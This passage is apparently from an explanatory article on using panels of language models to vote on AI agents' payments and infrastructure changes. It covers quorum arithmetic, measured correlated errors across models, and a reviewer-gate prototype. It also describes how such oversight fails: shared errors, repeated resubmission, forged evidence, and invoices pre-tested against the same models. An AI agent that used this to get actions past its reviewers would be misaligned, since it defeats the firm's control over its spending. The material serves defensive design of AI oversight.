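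The simplest remedy is to have the models vote on a fixed question. The agent proposes an exact transaction, including the chain, recipient, token and amount, and each model answers "approve" or "reject". deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing outputs to a common set of choices like this. The method suits payments well because a payment is already an exact message. However, the agent chooses the question, so the panel can reject a poor purchase but can't replace it with a better one.

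The alternative is to group answers by meaning. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) requires a deterministic function that puts answers with the same practical outcome into the same class. For payments, the function could compare the recipient, token and amount and ignore the wording. For a broad instruction such as "reduce our exposure to ether", it is hard to see what the function would compare. A firm could use another language model to decide which answers match, but that model's mistakes would then affect the count.

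### The arithmetic of shared errors

deVadoss and Artzt write that Byzantine fault tolerance assumes independent faults. He and Yu correctly say that it doesn't, because the theorems let up to *f* faulty participants work together in the most damaging way possible. Independence matters when someone estimates how likely it is that more than *f* will fail at once.

Suppose that four models each judge 10% of requests wrongly and that a decision needs three votes. The right answer wins only if at most one model is wrong. If the errors are independent, the probability that two or more are wrong is 1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³, or 5.2%. If the models share all their errors, it is 10%. The table also shows a case in which errors are shared on half of the requests and independent on the other half, and a panel of 100 models in which a decision needs 67 votes.

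| Panel | Errors | Right answer gets no quorum | Wrong answer gets a quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 models | Independent | 5.2% | 0.37% |
| 4 models | Even mix | 7.6% | 5.2% |
| 4 models | Fully shared | 10% | 10% |
| 100 models | Independent | Less than one in a billion | Practically never |
| 100 models | Even mix | 5% | 5% |
| 100 models | Fully shared | 10% | 10% |

Most failures of the independent four-model panel are ties, which delay a payment without losing any money. Wrongly approving a bad payment is worse, and it is 27 times as likely when the models share errors. Going from four models to 100 eliminates almost all of the independent errors but none of the shared ones. If errors were independent, requiring all four models to approve would cut wrong approvals to 0.01%, but it would also block 34% of good payments. With fully shared errors, the wrong approval rate would still be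 10%.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) confirms this pattern using votes from 28 language models on four tasks. In its statistical model, shared errors keep the failure rate above a minimum, however large the committee is. They can also change which voting threshold gives the lowest expected loss, so a firm that assumes the models err independently may set the wrong quorum.

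If the agent can resubmit a rejected request, the chance that a bad payment is eventually approved grows with each round of voting, as it does with human approvers. If each round independently has a 0.37% chance of approving the payment, it has a 17% chance of passing at least once in 50 rounds.

### How often models fail together

Engineers had similarly hoped that separate teams writing the same program would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar data call for launching a missile interceptor, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases. The versions were individually very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two cases.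 Versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

Language models share more than those students did, since their makers train them on much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. Among 71 models answering 14,042 questions, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Among 349 models answering a different set of 12,032 questions, the rates were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

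Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel loses in this way. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

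9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

By the same formula, 100 such models would be worth about 2.5 votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas nine models with independent errors would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 94% expected if errors were independent. Kohli deliberately drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, so many were hard. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a different task, choosing the better of two AI responses.

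A majority vote can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time.

A whole panel of models can fail together even when the correlation between pairs is low. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models of mid-2026. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could have scored above 94.8%. A statistical model built from the correlations between pairs predicted that all would fail on only 2.3%. With just 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from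 3% to 8%, but Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often every model fails.

Mixing model families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why with a formula. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both accept the same false claim with probability

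*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The researchers tested 15 models using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. For two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, that would reduce shared errors, where both are wrong at once, from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both error rates while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce them to 2.0%. In the actual measurements, mixing families reduced shared errors by a similarly small amount, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, mixing families slightly increased them.

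Some combinations do better. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, describes a study in which combining models improved reliability, but by less than half of what would be expected if the models' errors were independent. The gain depended mainly on which models the researchers combined. Choosing models by company is unreliable, since two Claude models in the Agent Money Benchmark responded in opposite ways to repeat charges.

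None of these studies measured a panel voting on payments, where the questions may be easier and the attackers more determined. The results still make it unreasonable to assume that four models are independent just because four different companies made them. A firm would have to test its own panel on the kinds of payments it handles.

### Budgets for honest mistakes

He and Yu turn such test results into voting rules. They distinguish *f* models that may break the protocol from models that follow it and judge badly. Of the latter, at most *e* approve the same bad action, and at most *u* fail to give a usable approval to a good one. A threshold of *q* votes out of *N* then has to meet three conditions:

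- *q* > *f* + *e*, so that a bad action can't pass.
- 2*q* − *N* > *f*, so that two conflicting decisions can't both pass.
- *q* ≤ *N* − *f* − *u*, so that a good action can pass.

With ten models, *f* = 1, *e* = 3 and *u* = 2, a threshold of six or seven works. If a shared flaw raises *e* to 6, no threshold works, because it must be at least eight to keep bad actions out and at most seven to let good ones through.

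These budgets depend on the quality of the tests used to set them. He and Yu suggest that the budgets expire after about 30 days, or immediately if any model changes version. They also warn that an average over ordinary tasks doesn't hold against an adversary who picks the task. A panel that is wrong on 1% of a firm's usual invoices may be wrong far more often on an invoice that a fraudster has tested against the same models.

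### Listing the groups that may fail together

A more thorough fix is to replace the number *f* with a list of groups of models that may fail together, such as all models from one company. The protocol must then work whenever all the faulty models belong to one group on the list.

The argument for quorums carries over. The protocol has to keep working if all the models in a group stop responding, so the models outside any one group must be able to form a quorum. The quorum of all models outside group A and the quorum of all models outside group B share only the models outside both groups. If some group C contained all of these shared models, it could vote one way in the first quorum and the opposite way in the second. So the protocol is safe only if no three groups on the list together cover all the models. If the list consists of every possible set of *f* models, three groups cover at most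 3*f*, and the condition becomes the familiar *n* > 3*f*.

Hirt and Maurer proved in 1997 that certain joint computations on secret data are possible exactly when this condition holds. Malkhi and Reiter applied the same idea to quorums in *Byzantine Quorum Systems* (1998).

If any one model family may fail as a whole, three families are too few, because together they cover the whole panel, even if it has 100 models. Four families are the minimum, and a quorum consists of all the models from any three of them. A panel with 40 models from one family and 20 from each of three others meets the condition, although it would fail a simple count because 40 is more than a third of 100.

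A firm needs only three families if a smart account counts the votes. A fourth is otherwise needed because a faulty group might tell different participants different things. If the account accepts one vote per model on a fixed transaction, the blockchain's validators settle how each model voted. The remaining requirement is that no two groups together cover every participant, and approval by two of three families meets it. This is an inference from the same argument, and it matches the earlier result that holders of key shares need only an honest majority.

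Either rule works only if the list is complete. If any two families might fail together, the minimum rises from four families to seven, or from three to five if a smart account counts the votes. In Kohli's test, all seven families were wrong together on 5.1% of items. To cover such cases, the list would have to include the entire panel as one group, and no voting rule could then satisfy the condition. Protection must then come from a check that fails for different reasons, such as a person or a program that compares each payment with past receipts. deVadoss and Artzt also suggest adding a simple rule-based system to a panel of neural networks.

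### When every model reads the same evidence

All the models on a panel can fail together even if they share no design or training. If four models read the same forged invoice, each may judge it sensibly and still approve a fraudulent payment.

He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, propose counting how many separate sources would have to be wrong before enough reviewers could be misled into approving an action. If three of five reviewers must approve and three of them read the same outdated record, the count is one. Adding reviewers while still requiring three approvals can never raise this number. Giving reviewers separate sources can raise it. For a payment, one model could read the invoice, another the original order and another the warehouse's delivery record.

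He and Yu illustrate this with a simulation of three reviewers, two of whom must approve an action. When all three used the same corrupted source, they approved 97.3% of unsafe actions if they were copies of one model and 96.8% if they were different models. With separate sources, copies of one model approved 6.7%. The simulation involved no real language models, and He and Yu set the probability that a bad source would mislead a reviewer, so the results follow from their assumptions and don't measure how easily real models are misled.

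### Semantic Quorum Assurance

In an earlier paper, He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, built a prototype of a diverse panel. It protects cloud systems instead of money. An agent trying to fix a database connection might, for example, open the database to the whole internet. Each change goes through five steps:

1. **Propose.** The agent submits the exact change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards and the evidence it used.
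2. **Select.** The system estimates how much damage the change could do and chooses two, four or seven reviewers. A fixed rule limits how many come from one model family and how strongly the errors of any two have been correlated in past tests.
3. **Review.** Each reviewer has a role, such as security auditor or database administrator. It works without network access on a read-only copy of the relevant data and signs its vote.
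4. **Count.** The system weights each approval by the reviewer's past reliability. Reviewers in certain critical roles can veto the change.
5. **Execute.** A separate gate verifies the signatures, recalculates which reviewers the rule should have chosen and only then makes the change.

Neither the agent nor the reviewers have credentials to make the change. If the gate works as designed, a change can't go through without the required votes, much as a payment can't leave a threshold wallet without enough key shares. He and Yu don't claim that the votes will be right, and they tested the votes' accuracy on 500 synthetic scenarios. The main results come from 120 unsafe and 250 safe changes that weren't used to tune the system, each tested five times.

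| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules without a model | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent checks its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| A panel of copies of one small model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| The full system without its diversity rules | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| The full system | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The full system approved an unsafe change in about two of 600 trials. The median delay was 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes and 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones. Both delays would be acceptable for most payments to suppliers.

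The comparison probably overstates the value of diversity. The panel of copies used a compact model, whereas the full system could also use two leading models, so some of the improvement may come from better reviewers. He and Yu also didn't test the best single reviewer alone. In Kohli's study, the best single reviewer did about as well as the whole panel. The result without the diversity rules is more informative, and suggests that diversity of models and roles together reduced unsafe approvals from 6.9% to 0.3%.

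When He and Yu simulated stronger correlation between reviewers, unsafe approvals rose to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5 and to 8.4% at full correlation. They used the same kind of statistical model that predicted less than half of the total failures in Chen's data, so the figures for partial correlation may be too low.

The selection rule limits the correlation between pairs of reviewers but doesn't check whether three groups could cover the panel. He and Yu acknowledge that it can miss failures involving three or more reviewers. The prototype had four types of model, so a panel of four could include one of each and survive the failure of any one type. But 164 of the 400 test requests went to panels of only two, where either reviewer can block a good change if both must approve, or let a bad one through if one approval is enough. Using so few reviewers is reasonable for changes that are easy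 to undo. Even a small payment is harder to undo, so a firm should also cap the total that panels of two can approve.

The tests omit the conditions that matter most for an agent that controls money. He and Yu state that they didn't evaluate financial transactions, and they don't list prompt injection attacks among their scenario types. They expect text that deceives one model family to be less likely to deceive the others, but they didn't measure this.
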